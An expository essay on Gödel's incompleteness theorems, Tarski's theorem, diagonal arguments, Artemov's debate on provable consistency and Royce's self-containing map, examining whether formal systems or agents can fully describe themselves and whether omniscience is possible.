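# Gödel's incompleteness theorems, complete self-description and omniscience

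## The claim and the concepts it uses

Kurt Gödel published his two incompleteness theorems in mathematical logic in 1931. They concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Any consistent system with enough arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor refute, and it cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel's proof relies on statements about numbers that are also statements about the system itself. Many writers have drawn the much broader conclusion that no sufficiently powerful system can fully describe itself. Some go further and conclude that perfect self-knowledge is impossible, and that therefore no omniscient being can exist.

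### The popular claim

People draw the broader conclusion in many settings. In *Gödel on the net*, the logician Torkel Franzén found that people invoked the theorem online every day, as often in discussion groups on politics and religion as in those on logic. According to *Gōdel's Incompleteness Theorem*, on the Buddhist website Pure Dhamma, Gödel proved that nobody can find a complete explanation of a system from within that system.

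Versions of the claim also appear in academic papers. The physicist Uri Ben-Ya'acov (2019), in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories*, takes the theorem to show that "logical systems are unable to refer to themselves logically", and infers that physicists can never have a final theory of the universe because they are part of it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Referential K-SAT and the Finite Analogue of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem*, start from the result that nobody can classify some logical formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable by inspecting only a small part of them. They conclude that "any system tasked with complete self-recognition is bound to face a structural blindness".

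Applied to an omniscient being, the claim yields an argument in four steps:

1. An omniscient being would know everything about itself.
2. To know everything about itself, and arithmetic besides, the being would have to be or contain a sufficiently powerful system that fully describes itself.
3. No sufficiently powerful system fully describes itself.
4. Therefore there is no omniscient being.

A blog post, *incompleteness and halting godel and turing* (2008), makes a similar argument from a related theorem, Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. The post extends the proof to "some kind of omniscient god" by counting whatever the god knows as part of the program. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth* (1988), the philosopher Patrick Grim developed more careful arguments against omniscience from the work of Gödel and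 of Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory.

### Omniscience and self-knowledge

Philosophers of religion usually define omniscience as knowledge of all truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition in terms of propositions: a being S is omniscient exactly when S knows every proposition that is true. A proposition is what a sentence states. It is true or false, and sentences in different languages can state the same proposition.

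This definition implies that S also knows which propositions are false. If q is false, then it is true that q is false, and S knows every truth. Alvin Plantinga, William Lane Craig and others add the condition that S believes no falsehood. This condition is redundant if nobody can believe the denial of something they know. Infallibility is a stronger property, because an infallible being could not have held a false belief, while a being that knows every truth might have been mistaken if things had gone differently.

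Omniscience also has weaker definitions. Richard Swinburne excludes future free actions from what an omniscient being has to know, and Yujin Nagasawa has suggested that a perfect being might count as omniscient without knowing all truths, if knowing them all would make it less powerful or less good. The four-step argument targets the unrestricted definition.

The definition covers self-knowledge without a separate clause, because the true propositions S knows include those about S's own knowledge. If p is true, S knows p. It is then also true that S knows p, so S knows that S knows p, and so on without end. If q is false, S does not know q, because nobody can know a falsehood (philosophers call this principle factivity). It is then true that S does not know q, so S knows that too. An omniscient being would therefore have a complete and correct account of what it knows and what it does not.

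First-person knowledge is harder to fit into the definition. Norman Kretzmann pointed out in 1966 that Jones, a patient with amnesia, may know that he himself is in the hospital without believing that Jones is in the hospital. Kretzmann held that only Jones can know what he knows in such a case, so no one else could be omniscient. That difficulty is about an omniscient being's knowledge of other people, but step 1 of the argument is about its knowledge of itself.

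Thomas Aquinas had reached step 1 by a different argument in the thirteenth century. The article *Whether God comprehends Himself?* in his *Summa Theologiae* opens with an objection drawn from Augustine, that God cannot comprehend himself because whatever comprehends itself is finite as regards itself, and God is infinite. Aquinas answers that to comprehend a thing is to know it as perfectly as it can be known. God's power of knowing is as great as his actuality in existing, so he knows himself as far as he is knowable. Aquinas adds that this does not make God finite, because God's intellect does not hold God the way a container holds its contents. God comprehends himself only in the sense that nothing in him is hidden from him.

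### Formal systems

The "system" in steps 2 and 3 is a formal system, which in logic means a language together with axioms and rules of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, there must be a mechanical method for deciding whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step applies the rules correctly. A machine can therefore check any purported proof line by line. There can be infinitely many axioms, as in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, so long as a machine can recognise each one.

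A toy system is enough to illustrate the vocabulary. Its sentences are "n is even" and "n is not even", for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its one axiom is "0 is even". It has two rules: from "n is even" one may derive "n + 1 is not even", and from "n is not even" one may derive "n + 1 is even". A proof that 2 is even takes three lines:

- 0 is even (axiom)
- 1 is not even (first rule)
- 2 is even (second rule)

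A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. The toy system is consistent, but adding "0 is not even" as a second axiom would let it prove both "n is even" and "n is not even" for every n. Similarly, in any system with ordinary logic, a single contradiction makes every sentence provable.

A system is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, where refuting a sentence means proving its negation. The toy system is complete, but without its axiom it proves nothing and is incomplete. Jon Charry's *Kurt Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* instead defines a complete theory as one that proves every true statement about its subject matter, and mentions the first definition in a note. The two definitions agree for a system that proves only truths. Completeness is relative to a language, so the toy system is complete even though its language cannot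 express 1 + 1 = 2.

A set is recursively enumerable if some computer program can list its members so that each one eventually appears. The provable sentences of any formal system form such a set, because a program can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length, check whether each string is a proof, and print the last line of each proof.

Being able to list a set is a weaker condition than being able to decide membership in it. For example, one can list all computer programs that eventually stop by running every program side by side, a few steps at a time, and writing down each one as it stops. But however long one waits, a program that has not yet appeared on the list may still stop later or may run forever. If a second program can list everything outside the set, one can decide membership by running both, because any given item must eventually appear on one list or the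 other. The toy system is decidable in this way, since either "n is even" or "n is not even" eventually appears among its theorems.

"Sufficiently powerful" has a technical meaning too. A system is powerful enough for the first incompleteness theorem if its theorems include the seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which govern zero, addition, multiplication and the step from each number to the next. One of these axioms is that zero does not come right after any number. The usual proofs of the second theorem require a somewhat stronger system.

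### Four meanings of "fully describes itself"

The phrase "fully describes itself" has no such agreed definition. It covers at least four different things a system might do.

- Encoding itself: containing a full description of its own structure, axioms or program text. Charry gives each symbol of arithmetic a number and so turns the formula 1 + 1 = 2 into the single number 2³¹ × 3³⁵ × 5³¹ × 7³⁷ × 11³³, and the same trick turns the axioms of arithmetic into numbers that arithmetic is itself about.
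- Expressing every truth about itself: having a sentence for each fact about itself, including which of its own sentences are true. English has sentences of this sort, such as "The English sentence 'Snow is white' is true".
- Proving every truth about itself: deriving, or in a mind's case knowing, each true sentence about itself. A consistent system that managed this would prove, among much else, the sentence that expresses its own consistency.
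- Predicting itself: answering correctly, in advance, every question about its own future output. A program with this ability could report at noon exactly what it was going to print at midnight.

A system can express a true sentence without being able to prove it. If the axiom is removed from the toy system, "2 is even" is still a true sentence of its language, but the system no longer proves it. Likewise, a program may store an exact copy of its own text and still have no way to work out what that text will make it do.

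Writers differ in which of the four meanings they have in mind. The blog post on halting concerns prediction, as does the work of the computer scientist David Wolpert. Scientific American reported his conclusion that the universe is beyond the grasp of any intellect that could exist within it. *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011) quotes a passage in which Gödel considers the possibility that the human mind is equivalent to a finite machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning". This is closest to the third meaning, but concerns knowledge rather than proof. Grim distinguishes "expressive" incompleteness, where a system lacks the predicates to express some properties of the objects it is about, from the kind in Gödel's theorem, where the system can express a sentence but cannot prove it.

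### Cantor's theorem and the diagonal method

Most theorems that people cite for step 3 are proved with a method that Cantor published in 1891, forty years before Gödel's paper. Cantor used it to show that every set has more subsets than members.

A small case shows how it works. The set {a, b, c} has three members and eight subsets: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b, c} itself. Let f be a rule that assigns a subset to each member, as follows:

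f(a) = {a, b}, f(b) = {c}, f(c) = {a, c}

The bracketed entries on the diagonal of this table show whether each member belongs to the subset that f assigns to it.

| | contains a? | contains b? | contains c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(a) | [yes] | yes | no |
| f(b) | no | [no] | yes |
| f(c) | yes | no | [yes] |

Reversing the diagonal turns yes, no, yes into no, yes, no. The subset with those answers is {b}, the set of members that do not belong to their own image under f. No member has {b} as its image, because {b} differs from f(a) in whether it contains a, from f(b) in whether it contains b, and from f(c) in whether it contains c.

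Every rule f misses some subset, and which one depends on the rule. If f(b) = {b}, for example, every member belongs to its own image. The set of members that do not belong to their own images is therefore empty, and f maps no member to the empty set.

A set with three members does not need this method, since three assignments cannot cover eight subsets. But the method involves no counting, so it also works for infinite sets. Let A be any set, and let f assign a subset of A to each member of A. Let D be the set of all members x of A that do not belong to f(x). Suppose f assigns D to some member d, so that f(d) = D. By the definition of D, d belongs to D exactly when d does not belong to f(d). But f(d) is D, so d belongs to D exactly when it does not, which is impossible. Hence f does not assign D to any member of A. Since A has at least as many subsets as members (pair each x with the set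 {x}), it has strictly more subsets than members.

Logicians call any proof of this form a diagonal argument. It starts with a supposedly complete list and constructs an item that differs from the first entry in the first place, from the second in the second place, and so on down the diagonal.

Noson Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, states the argument in a more general form, following work F. William Lawvere published in 1969. Let T be a set and Y a set of possible values, such as yes and no, and let f(t, s) be the value in row s and column t of a table whose rows and columns are labelled by the members of T. Let α be an operation that changes every value in Y into a different one, as negation swaps yes and no. Define g(t) = α(f(t, t)). If g were row s of the table for some s, then setting t = s would give f(s, s) = g(s)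 = α(f(s, s)), so α would leave f(s, s) unchanged, which contradicts its definition. So g is not a row of the table. Such an α exists whenever Y has at least two members, provided that any function from Y to itself is allowed.

Yanofsky draws the philosophical moral that a set of things cannot "describe" all of its own properties, which is close to step 3. In this theorem, describing them all means that for each property things in T might have, some thing in T has a row in the table that matches it, but no row matches the property g.

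Grelling's paradox, one of Yanofsky's examples, shows the same thing with words. Some adjectives, such as "polysyllabic", describe themselves, and others, such as "monosyllabic", do not. If we make a table of which adjectives describe which and reverse each entry on the diagonal, we get the property of not describing oneself. No adjective in the table can apply to exactly the adjectives with that property, because it would then apply to itself if and only if it did not. Lawvere obtained Gödel's first theorem from the same scheme, and *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) treats the halting problem alongside that theorem, with programs and their inputs in place of the adjectives.

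## Arithmetic: what a formal system can say and prove about itself

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard example of a system to which Gödel's theorems apply. Its language has the symbol 0, a stroke ′ for "the next number" (0′ is one, 0′′ is two), and signs for addition, multiplication and equality. It also has the usual logical words and variables that range over the whole numbers. Its axioms are the seven of Robinson arithmetic plus induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has a separate induction axiom for each property that its language can express.

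None of these symbols stands for a formula or a proof, so a sentence of PA can be about PA only through a code that represents formulas and proofs as numbers.

### Gödel numbering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* uses the same kind of code as Charry, but with smaller numbers: 1 for the symbol 0, 2 for the stroke and 5 for =. The formula 0 = 0 gives the sequence 1, 5, 1, which supplies the exponents of the first three primes:

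2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430

An expression can also be recovered from its number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so no two expressions share a number. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas and is numbered in a similar way.

Under this code, facts about formulas become facts about numbers. For example, being the number of an axiom is a property that a machine can check and PA's language can express. The most important formula of this kind is the proof predicate Prf(x, y), which is true exactly when x is the Gödel number of a PA proof of the formula with Gödel number y. For any particular n and m, PA proves Prf(n, m) if n codes a proof of formula m, and proves ¬Prf(n, m) if n does not, where ¬ means "not". In each case the PA proof follows the steps a machine would take to check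 the alleged proof line by line.

Provability is harder for PA to decide. Let Prov(y) abbreviate "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". If PA proves a formula, some number n codes the proof, and PA can prove that n does, so PA also proves that the formula is provable. If PA does not prove the formula, it can rule out each number individually as the code of a proof, without having any single proof that rules out all of them.

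### The diagonal lemma

A formula with one free variable, such as "x is even", expresses a property of numbers. Write ⌜D⌝ for the Gödel number of D. The diagonal lemma states that for every such formula A(x) there is a sentence D for which PA proves

D if and only if A(⌜D⌝).

So for any property that PA's language can express, some sentence is equivalent to the statement that its own Gödel number has that property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* proves this as follows.

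1. Let sub(m, n) be the Gödel number of the sentence that results when the numeral for n replaces the free variable in formula number m. A machine can calculate sub, so PA's language can express it and PA can prove its value in each particular case.
2. Given A(x), let B(x) be the formula "the number sub(x, x) has property A".
3. B(x) has a Gödel number. Call it k.
4. Let D be the sentence B(k), which is "the number sub(k, k) has property A".
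5. By definition, sub(k, k) is the Gödel number of the sentence that results when k replaces x in formula number k. Formula number k is B(x), so that sentence is B(k), which is D.
6. PA can prove that sub(k, k) = ⌜D⌝, and therefore proves that D holds if and only if ⌜D⌝ has property A.

Step 4 picks a diagonal entry in a table like Cantor's. The rows are formulas with one free variable, the columns are the Gödel numbers of those formulas, and the entry is B(x) with its own Gödel number substituted for x.

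The lemma guarantees that D and A(⌜D⌝) are equivalent, so both are true or both are false. It does not make them the same sentence or give them the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it suggests too much to describe D, as people often do, as a sentence that says of itself that it has property A.

### The first incompleteness theorem

Now let A(x) be "x is not the number of a provable formula", or ¬Prov(x). The lemma supplies a sentence G for which PA proves

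G if and only if ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

G is the Gödel sentence of PA. The first theorem follows in two halves.

**If PA is consistent, it does not prove G.** Suppose PA proves G. Then some number n codes the proof, so PA proves Prf(n, ⌜G⌝) and hence Prov(⌜G⌝). But PA also proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝), so it proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) and is inconsistent.

**PA does not refute G, given an assumption stronger than consistency.** Suppose PA proves ¬G. By the equivalence, it also proves Prov(⌜G⌝), which states that some number codes a proof of G. If PA is consistent, it does not prove G as well, so no number codes such a proof, and PA proves this for each number individually. PA therefore proves that some number has a certain property while proving of each number that it lacks the property. This is not a contradiction, because a proof is finite and cannot combine infinitely many results. Gödel had to assume that PA never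 behaves this way, a condition he named omega-consistency.

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption by using a different sentence, so that both halves need only consistency. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent in PA to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller Gödel number". Suppose PA is consistent and proves R, and let n be the number of the proof. No number smaller than n codes a proof of ¬R, and PA proves this because there are only finitely many cases. So PA proves that R has a proof with no smaller-numbered proof of ¬R. This is equivalent to ¬R, so PA also proves ¬R, which contradicts its consistency. Suppose instead that PA proves ¬R, again with a proof numbered n. By consistency, no number up to n codes a proof of R, and PA proves this too. So PA proves that any proof of R has a number larger than n, which is the number of a proof of ¬R. It follows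 in PA that R holds, which again contradicts consistency.

If PA is consistent, G is also true, because it is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G, and the first half of the argument showed that none does. A stronger system can prove G. For example, we can add G to PA as a new axiom and prove it in one line. But the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, as does every consistent formal system that extends PA.

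Some sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute are not about provability. One is Goodstein's theorem, proved by Reuben Goodstein in 1944, which states that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach 0, even though they grow enormously at first. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it.

Incompleteness also means that PA's axioms do not uniquely describe the whole numbers. PA does not prove G, so G is false in some structure that satisfies all of PA's axioms. Such a non-standard model contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by "infinite" elements. One of these elements satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of G", although it corresponds to no actual proof.

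### The second incompleteness theorem

The sentence Con(PA), which is ¬Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝), expresses the consistency of PA. The first half of the argument above showed that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove G. That argument concerns only finite strings of symbols, so we can translate it into arithmetic and carry it out in PA. PA therefore proves "if Con(PA), then ¬Prov(⌜G⌝)", and hence "if Con(PA), then G". If PA also proved Con(PA), it would prove G, so if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA). John von Neumann noticed this consequence within weeks of hearing Gödel announce the first theorem, and wrote to him about it in November 1930.

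To make the argument rigorous, one has to show that PA can carry out each step. In 1955, Martin Löb reduced what this requires to three derivability conditions. Here □A stands for Prov(⌜A⌝), "A is provable in PA", and → means "if … then".

- If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B): if an implication and its first part are provable, so is its second part.
- PA proves □A → □□A: if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

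The second theorem then takes seven lines.

1. PA proves G → ¬□G, by the choice of G.
2. PA proves □(G → ¬□G), by the first condition.
3. PA proves □G → □¬□G, by the second condition.
4. PA proves □G → □□G, by the third condition.
5. PA proves □G → □(0 = 1), because lines 3 and 4 make both □G and its negation provable if G is, and everything follows from a contradiction.
6. PA proves Con(PA) → ¬□G, by reversing line 5.
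7. PA proves Con(PA) → G, by the choice of G again.

PA also proves the converse. An inconsistent system proves everything, including G, so if G is not provable, the system is consistent. PA therefore proves that G and Con(PA) are equivalent. R. G. Jeroslow later found a proof of the second theorem that does not need the second condition.

The theorem implies that a consistent formal system can prove falsehoods about itself. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) gives a consistent system. This system proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that it is itself inconsistent, since it contains all of PA's axioms. It therefore refutes its own Gödel sentence, which is why Gödel needed omega-consistency.

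Other systems can prove that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved this in 1936 using a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers to infinite ordinals, up to one called ε₀. The second theorem implies that PA cannot prove this form of induction. A proof of Con(PA) inside PA would have been poor evidence that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency.

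Unlike the first theorem, the second depends on how a sentence expresses consistency. Suppose we count a proof of a formula only if no proof of its negation has a smaller number. If the system is consistent, the same formulas remain provable. But PA can now prove that 0 = 1 has no proof that counts. PA has a proof of ¬(0 = 1) with some number n and can prove that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger number would not count. This definition of provability comes from Rosser's sentence, and it does not satisfy all three derivability conditions. Most logicians regard the resulting sentence as an artificial substitute for a statement of consistency.

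### Truth

Provability in PA is at least expressible in PA. Alfred Tarski's theorem is that truth is not. Suppose some formula True(x) held of exactly the Gödel numbers of true sentences of PA's language. Apply the diagonal lemma to its negation. The lemma gives a sentence L such that

L if and only if ¬True(⌜L⌝).

If L is true, then True(⌜L⌝) holds, so L is false. If L is false, then True(⌜L⌝) does not hold, so L is true. Both cases are impossible, so no such formula exists. The liar paradox ("this sentence is false") uses the same argument, but here the conclusion is only that PA's language lacks a truth predicate for its own sentences.

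Gödel found a version of this result before the incompleteness theorems. In 1930 he was trying to prove the consistency of analysis, the theory of the real numbers, using only arithmetic. He needed a definition of arithmetical truth, ran into the liar paradox and concluded that arithmetical truth cannot be defined within arithmetic. Incompleteness follows quickly, because the set of provable sentences can be defined in arithmetic and so must differ from the set of true ones. If everything provable is true, some truths are therefore unprovable. This shorter proof does not produce an example of an unprovable truth. It also relies on the concept of truth, which many philosophers in Gödel's Vienna distrusted, and he took care to keep that concept out of the proof he published.

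### What Peano arithmetic achieves

PA encodes its own syntax. Its language has formulas that define its symbols, formulas, axioms and rules, and for every number, PA correctly decides whether that number codes a PA proof and, if so, which formula it proves. Gödel's work doesn't prevent a system from fully describing itself in this sense, and his proofs depend on such a description, since the diagonal lemma needs a system that can calculate with the codes of its own formulas.

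PA also proves a good deal about what it can and cannot prove. It proves that if PA is consistent, then its Gödel sentence G holds and is unprovable in PA. So a person who works through the first theorem and concludes "G is true if PA is consistent" has not reached a conclusion beyond what PA can prove.

Arithmetic can define truth in stages. The complexity of a sentence is the number of alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is" at its front. For each number n, there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for sentences with at most n blocks, beginning with "there is". For each such sentence A, PA proves that A is equivalent to Trₙ(⌜A⌝). The liar paradox does not arise, because a liar sentence built from Trₙ is not among the sentences Trₙ covers. Every sentence of arithmetic is covered by some Trₙ, but Tarski's theorem rules out a single formula that defines truth for all of them.

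These partial definitions let PA prove the consistency of each of its finite fragments. For any such fragment, PA proves that if 0 = 1 followed from the axioms, it would have a proof whose formulas all stay below some fixed complexity. The truth definition for that complexity then lets PA prove that the axioms are true, that the rules lead only from truths to truths, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so the fragment is consistent. So no finite set of axioms has exactly the theorems of PA, since PA would then prove its own consistency.

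Every PA proof uses only finitely many axioms, so PA is consistent if all its finite fragments are. PA proves the consistency of each fragment separately, using more and more complex truth definitions. It cannot prove its own consistency from these results because no single PA proof covers all the fragments.

The popular claim that a powerful system cannot fully describe itself is therefore true if it means that the system cannot express or prove every truth about itself, but false if it means that the system cannot encode itself. For example, every theorem of PA is true, but PA's language has no direct way to state this, because doing so requires a truth predicate for the whole language. Con(PA) is also true, and PA can express it but does not prove it.

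### Systems that escape the theorems

Gödel's theorems apply only to systems that meet certain conditions, and systems that don't meet them can be complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition alone is complete, and Thoralf Skolem did the same in 1930 for the multiplication of positive integers. In both cases a machine can decide which sentences are provable. Coding formulas as numbers requires both addition and multiplication, so neither system can encode its own proofs as PA does.

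A more surprising example is the theory of real closed fields, which axiomatises the addition and multiplication of real numbers. Tarski showed that this theory and elementary Euclidean geometry are both complete and decidable. Although the real numbers include the whole numbers, the theory is not as powerful as PA, because no formula in its language picks out exactly the whole numbers, and without such a formula it has no Gödel numbering. A machine can decide whether any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, such as x² + y² = 3, has a solution in real numbers. No general method can decide whether such an equation has a solution in integers, as Yuri Matiyasevich established in 1970 by completing earlier work of Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson.

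Gödel's theorem also does not apply to the set of all true sentences of PA's language, in this case because the set is not a formal system. It contains everything PA proves, together with G, Con(PA) and Goodstein's theorem. It is consistent, because no sentence is true together with its negation, and complete, because for every sentence either it or its negation is true. But no program can list its members. If one could, the set would be recursively enumerable, and PA's language has a formula for every recursively enumerable set. That formula would define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The set also has no Gödel sentence, because building one would require the same formula. So a complete and consistent body of arithmetical truth is logically possible, but Gödel's theorem implies that no machine can generate it.

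Some systems avoid the second theorem too. Dan Willard, a logician and computer scientist, constructed consistent systems of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. Their basic operations are subtraction and division. The relation "x times y equals z" is definable from these, but the systems do not prove that every two numbers have a product. They therefore cannot prove that the large numbers needed for coding always exist, so the usual proof of the second theorem fails for them.

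Willard's systems have short proofs of their own consistency because each has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from its axioms, including that one. The difficult part was showing, from outside the system, that adding this axiom does not create a contradiction. Systems that prove that every two numbers have a sum can verify only that certain restricted kinds of proof never lead to a contradiction. To verify this for ordinary proofs, a system must also give up the guarantee that sums exist.

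### Does Peano arithmetic prove its own consistency after all?

Reference works often summarise the second theorem as the claim that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The logician Sergei Artemov has disputed this summary since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). He accepts that PA does not prove Con(PA), but denies that Con(PA) is the right way to state PA's consistency.

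David Hilbert's programme in the 1920s was to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means. Artemov's *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) argues that Hilbert understood consistency as a series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. Con(PA) combines them into one sentence, "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The series and the sentence are equivalent for the ordinary whole numbers. But in non-standard models "every x" also covers extra elements, and in some of these models every statement in the series is true and Con(PA) is false. Relative to PA, Con(PA) is therefore a stronger claim than the series, and Artemov infers that the unprovability of Con(PA) does not show that PA's consistency is unprovable.

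He proposes proving an infinite series of statements with what he calls a selector proof. It consists of a computable function, the selector, which produces a PA proof of each statement in the series, and a single PA proof that the selector always succeeds. He points out that mathematicians already argue this way. For example, they prove that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial by giving a method that computes the coefficients for any pair, and then observing that the method always works.

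For consistency, the selector takes any derivation in PA and finds a number n that bounds the complexity of its formulas. It then uses the truth definition Trₙ to show that every line of the derivation is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1, which is false. PA proves that this procedure works for every derivation. Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends the construction to a wide class of systems, including standard set theory.

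Critics have mostly accepted the mathematics and questioned its significance. Timothy Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, replied that logicians had long known such results about fragments of PA and of set theory, and that he saw no new philosophical insight in this one.

Richard Kimberly Heck's *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) raises a more damaging objection. It shows that a weak part of PA can prove the following about every system T that contains Robinson arithmetic: for each number n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. This holds even if T is inconsistent, such as PA with the added axiom 0 = 1. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n does not code such a proof. If T is consistent, n does not code one, and T can prove this by a direct calculation. Proving that a system has this property therefore does not show that the system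 is consistent.

Artemov answered that this was not his proposal. Heck replied that Artemov's proof was only an informal version of the same claim. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), Artemov describes a selector that works by Heck's two cases and rejects it as "gerrymandered". He holds that a genuine consistency proof must also contain, as the argument from Trₙ does, a sound mathematical argument that no derivation ends in 0 = 1. He adds that defenders of the usual reading also rely on an informal judgement, since they reject the version of the consistency sentence based on Rosser's idea even though PA proves it.

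That reply is fair, but it leaves the informal argument to establish consistency, because the formal part of a selector proof does not distinguish consistent systems from inconsistent ones. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) makes this clearer by showing that, in general, a system T has a selector proof that a system W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This condition is trivial when W is T itself. PA does not meet it when W is PA with Con(PA) as an added axiom, so PA has no selector proof that this stronger system is consistent. Gadsby takes no side on whether selector proofs establish consistency, and notes that the selectors his general result supplies are not of the kind Artemov requires.

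Artemov also has to get from "PA proves that n does not code a contradiction" to "n does not code a contradiction", and does so one case at a time. For any particular proof p of a sentence A, PA proves that if p is a proof of A, then A. But PA cannot prove this for all the selector's proofs in a single sentence, because it would then prove Con(PA).

Artemov's argument may be a reason to stop summarising Gödel's theorem as "no system can prove its own consistency", since that phrase doesn't specify what counts as a statement of consistency or as a proof. The argument does not support the idea that PA proves every truth about itself. Con(PA) is a sentence of PA's language that is true of the ordinary whole numbers if PA is consistent, and Artemov agrees that PA does not prove it.

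## The regress argument: a map that contains itself and a program that prints itself

Peano arithmetic can encode itself, but an argument older than Gödel's theorems seems to rule out even this. A complete self-description would have to include a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on without end. The best-known illustration is a map of England drawn on the soil of England.

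### Royce's map of England

In the *Supplementary Essay* (1899) to his book *The World and the Individual*, the American philosopher Josiah Royce imagines that someone levels a patch of English ground and draws a map of England on it. The map must show every contour and marking on the surface of England, natural or artificial, including the map itself. It therefore has to contain a smaller picture of itself, which has to contain a smaller one still, and so on. If any of these maps had no map inside it, the original map would be incomplete.

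Royce grants that nobody could draw such a map, since the drawing would never end. But he asks what would follow if the map existed, however it came about. Infinitely many maps would then lie inside one another at the same time, with no last one. Yet a single plan, to map England exactly within England, would account for them all.

Royce used the map in a dispute with the British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who argued that any account of how things are related leads to further relations without end, and took this endlessness as a sign of contradiction. As Peters explains in *Resemblance made absolutely exact* (2008), Royce replied with the new mathematics of Georg Cantor and Richard Dedekind, in which an infinite collection can be perfectly definite. Dedekind defined a collection as infinite if its members can be paired one to one with the members of a part that leaves something out. An infinite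 collection is therefore one that contains an exact image of itself as a part. For example, the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … pair off with the even numbers 2, 4, 6, …, which pair off with the multiples of four 4, 8, 12, … Each series lies inside the previous one, just as each map does.

Royce went further and held that the universe "contains a complete and perfect image, or view of itself". He called ultimate reality the Absolute, and thought it was a self that knows an endless series of facts about itself all at once. This conclusion depends on his idealism, the view that nothing is a fact unless it is present in experience. If the Absolute experiences something, that experience is a further fact, so the Absolute must experience it too. Someone who rejects idealism can accept that the map is coherent without accepting that the universe contains an image of itself.

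Reviewers at the time also had doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Josiah Royce Collection*, Charles Sanders Peirce sharply criticised the book's use of logic, and Royce then began an ambitious study of mathematical logic. Many readers know the map from Jorge Luis Borges, who drew a more sceptical conclusion from it. As Peters reads him, Borges saw such images as showing the paradoxes in any attempt at perfect duplication.

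### The argument against a self-knowing agent

Applied to an agent, the regress argument runs as follows:

1. A perfectly self-knowing agent contains a complete and accurate representation of itself as it is at that moment.
2. The representation is only a part of the agent, which also needs parts that read the representation and act on it.
3. A complete representation has a separate part for each part of the thing it represents.
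4. So the representation contains a smaller representation of itself, which contains a smaller one again, and so on without end.
5. No agent contains an endless series of representations.
6. Therefore no agent is perfectly self-knowing.

Premise 5 excludes even a finished series of descriptions, so the argument also applies to an agent that has always had a self-description. People often argue only that the agent would never finish writing its self-description, which is weaker because it does not apply to such an agent.

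Philosophers have rejected different premises. Aquinas would deny premise 2 in God's case, since he rejected the comparison with a container. Royce accepted that a self-knowing being contains an image of itself and that this leads to an endless series of images, but he saw nothing impossible in such a series.

### Counting the states of a finite agent

A simpler argument applies to finite agents and makes no assumption about how the representation works. Suppose the agent's full state consists of n bits and the representation occupies k of them, where k is smaller than n. The other n − k bits can vary while the representation stays the same, so each state of the representation occurs with 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different full states. It can completely and correctly describe at most one of them.

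Suppose an agent has three bits and uses the first two to represent its whole state. The representation is 01 whether the whole agent is in state 010 or 011. If 01 means "the whole is in state 010", the agent misdescribes itself when it is in state 011. Larger agents have the same problem. If the representation takes up all but ten of an agent's bits, each state of the representation corresponds to 1,024 states of the whole agent.

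No notation avoids this, because the count is the same for every code. But the argument assumes that the representation is a proper part of the agent. The agent's whole state differs in each of the 2ⁿ cases, so it distinguishes them all. Royce noted that a finite system can correspond exactly to the whole of itself, as when the letters a, b, c, d correspond to b, c, d, a. In this sense, though, a stone represents its own state perfectly, and nobody would call that self-knowledge.

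The argument also assumes that all 2ⁿ states can occur. If the second half of an eight-bit memory always copies the first half, only 16 of the 256 states can occur, and the first four bits are enough to identify the current one.

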